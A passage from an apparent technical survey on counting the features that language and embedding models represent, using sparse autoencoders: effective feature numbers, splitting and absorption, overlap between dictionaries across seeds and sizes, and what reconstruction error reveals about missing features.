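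$$p_i = \frac{\text{total activation of latent } i}{\text{total activation of all latents}}$$

Here p_i is a share and no longer a prevalence, so a strong latent can have a larger share than a weak one that fires equally often. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If 1,000 latents have equal shares, F is 1,000. If ten account for 90 percent of the activation and the other 990 divide the rest equally, F is about 22. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species, which is low when a few species make up most of the animals in a forest. F belongs to a family of measures called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare items. The simplest counts every latent that fires at all, and another gives even less weight to rare latents than F does.

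Bereska and colleagues divide F, the effective number of features, by the dimension of the layer and treat a result above 1 as superposition. They applied the measure to Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs with 32,768 latents and 20,000 samples of text. The highest value came from the output of an early block of neurons, which has 512 dimensions and where about 21,000 latents fired. They give F as 5,600 in one part of the paper and about 10,000 in another, which would be 11 or 20 features per dimension.

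F cannot exceed the number of latents that fire, so an F above d is no better proof of superposition than a count of live latents. Superposition is still possible when F is below d. For example, a layer with 512 dimensions might represent several thousand features and have an F of only 300 if a few of them dominated the activation.

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to represent the features without interference. This interpretation comes from a theorem about compressing symbols that arrive one at a time, but a layer represents many features at once. In their example, a network has 1,000 features and an F of 50. Fifty neurons allow only 50 directions at right angles to each other, so some of the 1,000 features would have to overlap, even if most of them rarely occurred.

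The measure works better for comparing networks. In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, values calculated from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with those calculated directly from the networks' weights. Bereska and colleagues also used networks with 64 neurons, trained on a simple logical task, to test whether F keeps rising as the dictionary grows. F levelled off when the sparsity penalty λ was at least 0.1, but kept rising when λ was 0.01, which they attributed to the SAE dividing features into smaller and smaller pieces. At a λ of 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely. Since F depends on these settings, they recommend using it to compare networks analysed with the same type of SAE, not as a literal count.

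Even with a perfect dictionary, F could be far below M. If feature frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly and all features were equally strong, F would be about 1,150 for a list of 21,000 features, about 11,000 for a list of a million, and about 500,000 for a list of a billion. The gap widens as the list gets longer because each additional feature is rarer than the last.

Very rare features hardly affect F, just as they hardly affect the FVU. If a layer with an F of 5,600 and an average of 50 active features gained a billion equally strong features, each present on one token in ten billion, F would rise only to about 5,800.

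## Whether dictionaries of different sizes find the same features

The effective number of features, like the other frequency-based estimates, is calculated from the latents of one dictionary. Another dictionary trained on the same activations might divide them up differently, in which case a count of latents would depend on the dictionary's training as well as on the model. Researchers can check this by training several dictionaries on one model, varying the size, random starting weights or training text, and seeing which latents they share.

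### Splitting and absorption

Some of a larger dictionary's additional latents result from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one, rather than from finding things that a smaller dictionary missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from Anthropic. A small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three latents, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encoded plain text.

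Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found something similar with the letter L. One Gemma Scope dictionary had a latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a problem for understanding a model, since both latents are easy to recognise. But it makes features harder to count, because we can't tell from the latents alone whether the model has one feature for the letter or two.

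Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to track a general property but doesn't fire on some inputs that have it, because a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied this with first letters, since it is obvious which tokens start with S. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 latents, they found a latent that fires on most of these tokens, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word, and a latent for "short" fires instead.

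That second latent's direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with a linear probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues switched the latent off and asked the model for the first letter of "short", its preference for S over other letters dropped sharply. When they first removed only the S component from the latent, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

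Training favors this arrangement because it is sparser. Two latents must fire on "short" if the letter and the word have separate latents, but only one must fire if the word's latent already includes the letter. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles to each other and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a blend of both features.

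The SAE in this experiment still had four latents for four features, so absorption left the count correct even though one direction was wrong. In a more extreme case, every word starting with S could have its own latent, leaving no words to activate the general latent, and a count would miss the general feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and their results suggest that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity is not enough to eliminate it.

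### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new. They add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered what the latent represents, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, they can swap the latent with its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

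Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 small, a latent in the larger dictionary counted as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When it fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 22 percent higher than usual, compared with 13 percent for the larger dictionary.

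The larger dictionary had 768 additional latents, so at this size most of the growth was in latents that captured new information. But both dictionaries are very small, with one and two latents for each of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Leask and colleagues increased the dictionary size in steps up to 12,288 latents. At each step, adding the new latents reduced the error on average, and so did replacing old latents with the corresponding, more specific ones.

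The cosine rule can also misclassify combinations of features as new. If a latent represents three features in equal amounts, and the features are at right angles to each other, its cosine with each is 0.58. The rule would count this latent as new even if the smaller dictionary had a latent for each of the three features.

Leask and colleagues found latents that looked like combinations, because each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. They use colored shapes to illustrate why a larger dictionary would learn such latents. To represent three colors and three shapes, a dictionary needs six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so only one fires, which a sparsity penalty favors. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, 200 features could turn into 10,000 latents.

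They then tried to break latents into parts by training another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 small dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each latent. For example, the entries for the Albert Einstein latent included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's entries and asked it to choose the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

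The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent dictionary. Replacing each entry with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. The larger dictionary therefore seems to reuse many of the features a smaller one would find.

The researchers chose the number 2,304, and the meta-SAE explained just 55 percent of the variance of the latents' directions, so the result doesn't show that the 49,152 latents represent only 2,304 features, or three per dimension instead of 64. Two directions can also have a component in common without either being only a combination of such components. Science, fame and Germany describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, and much of what distinguishes the two could be in the unexplained 45 percent.

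Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether such units exist. Their experiments used two fairly small models and dictionaries of at most 98,304 latents.

### Changing only the random seed

If dictionaries are finding the model's own features, two of the same size, trained on the same text in the same order, should be much more alike than two of different sizes. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights.

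Researchers trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the output of a block of neurons and matched their latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, 42 percent of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30 percent of 131,072 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Matching each latent to its closest counterpart instead, as in the mean max cosine similarity, made almost no difference.

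Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 42 percent chance of turning up in each of the other SAEs, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight. The chance of recurring therefore evidently varies widely between latents, from almost never to almost every time.

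This also rules out a simple way of estimating M. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The same calculation for the two Pythia SAEs gives 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 features. But it assumes that every feature is equally likely to be learned and that every latent is a real feature. The results from nine seeds contradict at least one of these assumptions.

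Some of the latents that don't recur still capture meaningful patterns. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could predict quite well when the latent would fire, although the latent matched with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. On average, shared latents were easier to describe, but many unshared ones had good descriptions too. Each training run therefore seems to miss meaningful patterns that another run finds. A good description doesn't show that the model represents a pattern as a single unit, though, since "blue square" is also easy to describe but may be represented as "blue" and "square" separately.

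Latents that fired rarely were the least likely to recur, as expected if they had too few training examples, though some frequent ones didn't recur either. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while a larger dictionary or more active latents reduced it. SAEs trained with a penalty on activity shared more latents with one another than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries of this kind had found more than 90 percent of latents in common.

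Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Comparisons within that collection may therefore show more agreement than comparisons between independently trained SAEs would.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs diverge as they get larger. The share of latents they have in common does fall, but the number in common can still rise. Peng and colleagues repeated the test on Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search.

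| Latents in each SAE | Latents matched across two seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% |

The share fell by almost half, but the largest pair had 38 times as many matches as the smallest. For a lower bound on M, the number of matches matters more than the share.

### Why small dictionaries might find real features

Peng and colleagues argue that a model can have a definite set of features even though SAEs disagree. By their uniqueness theorem, an exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K of them. For nearly every possible set of M feature directions, a related theorem gives a stricter limit. An exact dictionary of size N, larger than d but smaller than M, must on some input use at least

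$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-N}{M}$$

entries. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10 percent smaller than M would need more than 300 active entries. Even a slightly undersized dictionary would have to be much less sparse.

Both theorems are about perfect reconstruction. Real SAEs are inexact and probably much too small, so Peng and colleagues proved another result, which they call the recovery principle. Number the features from the most to the least prevalent, with p_i for the prevalence of feature i. A dictionary of size N recovers feature i if

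$$p_i \ge B\sum_{j>N} p_j$$

The sum is the total prevalence of the features ranked below N, which the dictionary has no room for. A feature counts as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant B depends on how close this match has to be, but not on N or M. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, so a larger dictionary recovers more of the ranked features, including those a smaller one recovered.

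In the simplest case, only two features are present at a time. All inputs about tennis in England lie in one plane, and all inputs about tennis and Rafael Nadal lie in another. To reconstruct both kinds of input well, a dictionary needs a pair of latents that spans each plane, at least approximately. The two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for tennis, so the pairs must share a latent that points along that line. Peng and colleagues used AI to complete the proofs and provide versions that a computer can verify.

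The principle requires the SAE to use the right number of active latents, K, and to come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Every feature must also sometimes occur without each of the others. Even then, the guarantee is weak. If prevalence is proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), the number of features it covers grows only as

$$N^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

Ignoring the constant, the guarantee for a dictionary of 131,072 latents is about 360 features if α is 1, and about five if α is 0.163, the value from the GPT-4 error curve. Under Zipf's law, α is zero and the guarantee doesn't grow with the dictionary. The theorem therefore cannot predict how many latents two dictionaries should share. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

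A version of the principle covers features such as "pet" and "dog", where one implies the other. For these features, the theory predicts that splitting disappears as the dictionary grows further. A dictionary with room for one latent learns a blend that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With room for three, it learns "pet", "dog" and "cat", so it again has a latent for pets in general.

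This version guarantees only that latents fire on the right inputs. Part of the "pet" direction can move between the parent's latent and the child's without changing when either one fires. Comparing directions can therefore miss a feature that both dictionaries have found.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2, which has 3,072 dimensions, and on Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which has 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, allowing 32 active latents in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest.

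The theory predicts that latents from small dictionaries should reappear in larger ones. Of the 4,096 latents in one Gemini dictionary, 73 percent had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. For Nemotron, the share was 69 percent. More prevalent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with at least 16,384 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one at least 80 percent of the time. This link between prevalence and persistence would also appear if SAEs learned frequent patterns more reliably, whether or not the patterns were features of the model.

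Features that are common in two collections of text should also appear in dictionaries trained on either one. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the full set of texts and on four parts of it, such as the datasets with and without material from Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 percent of the latents matched, depending on the pair. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. At most 15 percent of those directions matched, and usually about 1 percent. The overlap between dictionaries therefore doesn't follow from the similarity of the texts alone. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be at right angles to each other and small changes in the data can rotate them.

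Peng and colleagues tested whether lost parents return, using word beginnings, places and the classification of species. On average, the best latent for a category matched it most closely in the two largest dictionaries, for both broad and narrow categories. In the Gemini dictionaries, the prefix "a" followed the predicted sequence. With 512 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on at least 88 percent of words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the best latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24 percent of the "ab" words, which had their own latent. With 131,072, the best latent again fired on at least 93 percent of each group, and the longer prefixes also had their own latents.

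However, the dip in the middle disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents instead of 32 or 64. In this case, splitting seems to have come mainly from setting the number of active latents too low.

This may explain the combinations that Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 dictionaries averaged between 35 and 44 active latents at every size, because they all used the same sparsity penalty. If the layer represents more features than that at once, a dictionary has to combine some of them, however many latents it has. But Leask and colleagues did not vary the penalty, so their results cannot show whether a less sparse dictionary would have learned "scientist" and "Einstein" separately.

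Small dictionaries can also combine features that have little in common. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary has separate latents for these. Counting latents would therefore underestimate the number of features when the dictionary is small, and overestimate it when the dictionary is large enough to have latents like "blue square".

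### Lower bounds from latents that recur

Latents that recur in several dictionaries are better candidates for features than latents that appear only once, so counting them gives a tentative lower bound on M. The counts for dictionaries of 4,096 latents are not evidence of superposition, because each is smaller than the model's number of dimensions, so the features could all be at right angles. Gemini's count is 2,974 (73 percent of 4,096), slightly below its 3,072 dimensions, and Nemotron's is 2,841, well below its 4,096 dimensions.

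The dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different texts exceed this limit. Between 26 and 59 percent of their latents match, which is about 4,300 to 9,700 latents, or roughly one to three per dimension. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by when they fire, and found 1.2 to 2.6 matches per dimension for Gemini and 1.2 to 2.4 for Nemotron.

The counts are higher at 32,768 latents. The last column of the table gives the share of matched latents that would have to be distinct features for M to exceed d. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions and Llama 3 8B has 4,096.

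| Model | Comparison | Matched latents | Per dimension | Share needed for M > d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embedding | 4,096 latents, with five larger SAEs | 2,974 | 0.97 | – |
| Nemotron embedding | 4,096 latents, with five larger SAEs | 2,841 | 0.69 | – |
| Gemini embedding | 32,768 latents, with two larger SAEs | 15,881 | 5.2 | 19% |
| Nemotron embedding | 32,768 latents, with two larger SAEs | 12,750 | 3.1 | 32% |
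| Gemini embedding | 32,768 latents, two seeds | 17,856 | 5.8 | 17% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 latents, two seeds | about 13,800 | 18 | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 latents, two seeds | about 39,000 | 9.6 | 10% |

The numbers for dictionaries of 32,768 latents depend somewhat on sparsity. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents instead of 64, the number of latents that persisted was 12,893 for Gemini and 13,609 for Nemotron.

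Chance alone cannot explain the matches, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions practically never have a cosine of 0.7. But the threshold is lenient, since it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. A latent halfway between two features at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so it would count as a match for a latent that represents just one. A match shows two dictionaries learned something similar, but either or both could have the direction wrong.

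Different dictionaries can also share an error. All the SAEs in each comparison had the same basic design and objective, so if using one latent for a combination of two features reduces the number of active latents in one SAE, it will do so in the others too. A frequent combination could therefore recur for every seed and at several sizes. Training on different texts helps to rule this out only if the combination is common in one collection and rare in the other. The last column matters because some persistent latents may be combinations. If only a tenth of Gemini's 15,881 persistent latents were distinct features and the rest were combinations, the experiment would not show that M exceeds d.

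Near-duplicates are less of a concern. Two latents in one dictionary might represent the same feature and each match a latent in the other dictionary. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between training texts, excluding every pair in which either latent had another close match. The range hardly changed, going from 26–59 percent to 25–57 percent.

Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models. The models have different vector spaces, so the researchers could compare latents only by when they fire. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest dictionaries had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gave about 27,000. These latents are unlikely to be accidents of one model's geometry, but they could still represent combinations that are common in the texts, because the researchers trained both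 dictionaries on almost the same collection.

The embedding results may not apply to the activations inside a model that generates text, because an embedding summarises a whole passage, while an ordinary activation vector belongs to a single token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. The Pythia and Llama counts come from ordinary language models, but they were measured on the output of a block of neurons. Paulo and Belrose also did not test whether the shared latents persist in larger dictionaries.

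Other errors make the counts too low. The counts leave out real features that only one of the dictionaries happened to learn, features whose direction shifted because of a parent feature, and features too rare for either dictionary to learn. The counts were also still rising at the largest dictionary size for which Peng and colleagues compared seeds. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 latents multiplied the number of Gemini matches by five, so larger dictionaries would probably raise the lower bound further.

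## What the unexplained error says about missing features

A feature that no latent represents still contributes to the activation vectors, so it ends up in the SAE's error, x − x̂. If researchers could tell this part of the error from the rest, they could estimate how much a dictionary is missing without training a larger one. Engels and colleagues tried this on the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

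### Linear and nonlinear error

The method depends on how well a linear function of the activation vector can predict the SAE's error. Suppose an SAE misses one feature, whose direction is at right angles to all the others. The error is then the part of the vector that lies along that direction, and a linear projection recovers it exactly. Errors that the SAE introduces are usually harder to predict this way. The encoder sets many latent activations to zero, so when it activates the wrong latent, or the right one too weakly, the resulting error is not generally a linear function of the vector.

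The researchers fed the models 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out roughly the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs find early tokens easier to reconstruct. This gave them about 247,000 activation vectors. They used 150,000 of these to find the d-by-d matrix B that best predicts the error, and measured its accuracy on the other 97,000. Leaving out a constant, the split is

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

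The linear part accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. Its share was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The cosine between Bx and x was only about 0.5, which suggests that B does more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which are about 10 percent too short in Gemma Scope. If B only corrected length, Bx would point in almost the same direction as x.

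The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear formula explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. We would expect this if the error consisted of missing features. If those features are at right angles and feature i always has strength s_i when present, the squared length of the error is the sum of s_i² over the features present. The dot product of x with the fixed vector s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … gives the same sum.

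But the error's length could be predictable even if no features were missing. If some direction in the layer tracked how complicated a passage is, and SAEs did worse on complicated passages, a linear formula could use that direction to predict the size of the error, whatever the error contained. Engels and colleagues found that the same tokens tend to be difficult for small and large SAEs. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation vector or the model's prediction loss, predicted the error's size much less accurately than the full vector did.

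They also found that the squared length of the activation vector itself is almost perfectly predictable, and took this as reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. But any vectors clustered far from zero will pass this test, because their length depends mostly on how far they extend in the direction of the cluster.

### How the error changes as dictionaries grow

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared dictionaries ranging from 16,384 to about 1 million latents, choosing those with an L0 close to 60. The version of the paper that Engels and colleagues published in 2025 gives this fit for the total error:

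$$\text{FVU}(N) = 0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

The nonlinear error stayed close to 0.122 at every dictionary size. The fitted constant is 0.186, so about 0.064 of the error is linear but doesn't shrink as latents are added. The researchers attribute the part that does shrink to absent features, which a larger dictionary would find.

| Latents (N) | Shrinking error | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
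|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |

It is tempting to read the total number of features off this curve by asking when the shrinking term runs out. It never reaches zero, so someone has to choose a tolerance τ below which the missing features no longer matter. The required number of latents is then

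$$N = \left(\frac{2.708}{\tau}\right)^{1/0.317}$$

| Tolerance (τ) | Latents needed | Latents per dimension (d = 3,584) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 47 million | 13,000 |
| 0.001 | 67 billion | 19 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance multiplies the estimate by about 1,400, and the data provide no basis for choosing one tolerance over another. Even 1 percent of the variance could come from billions of rare features.

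The stricter tolerances also require a long extrapolation, since 47 million latents is 45 times the size of the largest dictionary and 67 billion is about 64,000 times. If the shrinking term had the same value at 1 million latents but an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.317, it would need about 1.3 trillion latents to reach 0.001. With an exponent of 0.4, it would need about 7 billion.

The measurements would look the same if the features ran out at some point, as with the GPT-4 curve, which also had a constant term. If there were exactly 47 million features, the error that no dictionary could remove would be 0.196 instead of 0.186. The nonlinear error can't show which figure is right, because nobody knows how much of the other 0.064 is permanent.

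Every row of the table exceeds d, but the rows count latents, which may split or combine features. The curve shows that the error keeps falling well after the number of latents passes the number of dimensions. The error also falls much faster than it did when OpenAI's researchers trained SAEs on random vectors, where the exponent was about 0.04. This is some evidence for superposition, although latents for frequent combinations of features would also reduce the error.

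Engels and colleagues also found a nonlinear error that stayed constant as dictionaries grew in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but in four other Gemma layers the error fell somewhat. That trend is less certain because fewer SAEs were available for those layers.

### Missing features can look nonlinear

If features overlap heavily, some of the error from missing ones is nonlinear. Suppose two equally common and equally strong features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and an SAE has found only the first. The error is then the second feature's entire contribution. The best linear formula for the error has to apply the same multiplier to both features, so it predicts only half of the error's variance. The other half counts as nonlinear, even though the SAE reconstructs the first feature without error.

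If the SAE had found neither feature, the error would be x itself, which is linear in x, and if it had found both, there would be no error. Nonlinear error therefore rises and then falls as the SAE learns more of the features. For a very large number of random feature directions, if missing features account for a share f of the total variance, the nonlinear error is f(1 − f) of the total variance.

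Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. They built artificial vectors from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 present at a time, and removed some directions to imitate an incomplete dictionary. They expected the reconstruction and the linear prediction together to explain a constant share of the variance. Instead, that share formed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle, the shape that f(1 − f) gives. They suggested that random directions lack the structure of real latents.

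A more realistic simulation worked better. The researchers used a Gemma SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, which made the SAE's 16,384 latents the true features. They added one kind of noise to the activations to represent structure that no SAE could learn, and another to the SAE's output to represent its mistakes. Their estimates of the two correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90. The method therefore works if a layer's unknown features are arranged like the latents of a fairly small dictionary.

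In layer 20, the shrinking error fell from 0.125 to 0.033, while the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the missing features had overlapped at random with the ones already found, the nonlinear error should have fallen by about 0.08, unless something else made up the difference. The missing features therefore seem to lie mostly in directions where the known ones contribute little. This isn't evidence against superposition, because there could still be many more missing features than such directions, but it suggests that features are arranged quite differently from the random directions in the capacity theorems.

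### Does the nonlinear error contain features?

Engels and colleagues suspected that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's mistakes and contains few features that a larger SAE would find. To test this, they split the error of an SAE with 16,384 latents into its linear and nonlinear parts, which were similar in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 59 percent of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54 percent in the linear part.

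Llama 3.1 70B also described 1,000 latents from each new SAE, then predicted from the descriptions alone when the latents would fire. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the latents trained on linear error. In a further test of 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation vector than the length of the linear error.

All these results go in the expected direction, but the differences between the new SAEs are small. An SAE can explain 41 percent of the nonlinear error, so the error has some structure. That structure could come from undiscovered features or from features already in the original dictionary. When an existing latent fires too weakly, part of its direction is left in the error, and a new SAE can learn it again. Comparing the new latents with the original dictionary would help distinguish the two.

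If the nonlinear error came from a poor encoder, a better encoder should reduce it. The researchers kept each dictionary's directions and number of active latents but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good combination of latents for each input. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error stayed almost the same. So if the nonlinear error consists of mistakes, they probably come from the dictionary's directions or the limit on active latents.

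Some of the nonlinear error can be predicted from earlier parts of the model. The outputs of SAEs on components feeding into layer 20 explained 4 to 14 percent of it. The SAE's own reconstruction explained 50 percent, but this is less informative, since the nonlinear error is defined using that reconstruction.

When Engels and colleagues replaced a model's activations with SAE reconstructions, its predictions got worse. Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error is therefore not just noise with no effect on later layers. This doesn't establish that features are missing, because an SAE's mistakes could also distort predictions when no feature is absent.

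### What harmful errors reveal

An earlier result seemed to show that SAE errors were unusually harmful. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. The reconstructions were shorter than the original vectors, but this did not explain the difference, because shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect.

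Gurnee thought the SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model represents, possibly including features that are always present. For instance, GPT-2 small's representation of a token's position occupies about 20 dimensions, so an SAE needs about 20 active latents just to reproduce it accurately.

A commenter suggested the opposite, that the harmful errors might be a sign that SAEs had found the right directions. Later layers read particular directions and may not respond to small changes along each one. A random change is spread thinly over all of these directions, so it could have little effect. An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths concentrates its error on a few of them, which could change what the next layers compute.

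The comparison was unfair because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random vectors lie mostly in directions to which the model is relatively insensitive. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced the random vectors with the difference between two real activations, which is a sum of feature directions if the linear representation hypothesis is right. They also tried differences between artificial vectors with the same averages, variances and correlations as real activations.

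By these comparisons, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average. The match was close in layer 6 but varied a lot between layers, so some of the original puzzle remains. The real and artificial differences had almost the same effect on the model. This limits what we can learn from the size of the harm, because noise with the right variances and correlations does about as much damage as a combination of real features.

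*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. Removing the SAE errors from the part of the model responsible for this task destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of SAE latents from later layers recovered it completely. The researchers suggest that the errors may contain intermediate features spread across several layers. Alternatively, a reconstruction without its error may be unlike any vector the model normally produces, so the next layers cannot process it properly.

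*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that, with its own SAE design, the model predicts text better from reconstructions than from the original activations. The error was almost exactly at right angles to the gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the prediction loss most. Yet adding the perpendicular part of the error back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33. A tiny change in that direction would have barely affected the loss, so the error must have been large enough to affect it in ways that the gradient does not capture. The improved predictions conflict with the results for GPT-4 and Gemma 2, where reconstructions made predictions worse. The SAE design may explain the difference.

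A smaller error also doesn't guarantee that an SAE's latents explain a model's behavior better. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs trained at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. Across three tasks, the reconstruction error on a prompt was barely correlated with errors in predicting the direction of the latents' combined effects. The correlations were between −0.11 and −0.01, so predictions were, if anything, slightly better on prompts with larger reconstruction errors.

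### Undetected rare features

Of the possible explanations for the error, undetected rare features would most directly support extensive superposition. They are consistent with the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow, since larger dictionaries do have latents for rarer concepts. But they are a poor explanation for the part that stays the same over a 64-fold increase in dictionary size, unless nearly all the features responsible are too rare for even the largest dictionary to capture. Features that rare would have to be extremely numerous or strong to account for 12 percent of the variance.

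Training can leave even a common feature in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition under which this can be stable. Roughly, the missing feature must vary enough while a latent that could have absorbed part of it is inactive. A feature that occurs only with a more general one does not meet this condition. For example, if "poodle" appears only when "dog" does, the latent for "dog" can reduce the error by tilting towards "poodle". The error should therefore contain mostly features that occur independently of those already found, while the absorbed features distort the dictionary's directions.

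A dictionary with a modest error can also be very incomplete. On the harder version of the artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the features, and three other types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Rare features may be easier to find by changing the text than by studying the error. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens of general text might appear thousands of times more often in specialist writing. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. Finding a million new features this way would be strong evidence for a larger M.

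### Dense structure

Some of what a layer represents may not be sparse. SAEs often have dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were a side effect of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed from the activations all the directions the dense latents covered, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the model.

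Several kinds had a recognisable function:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some help to control how confident the model's predictions are. Switching off one of these changed how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.
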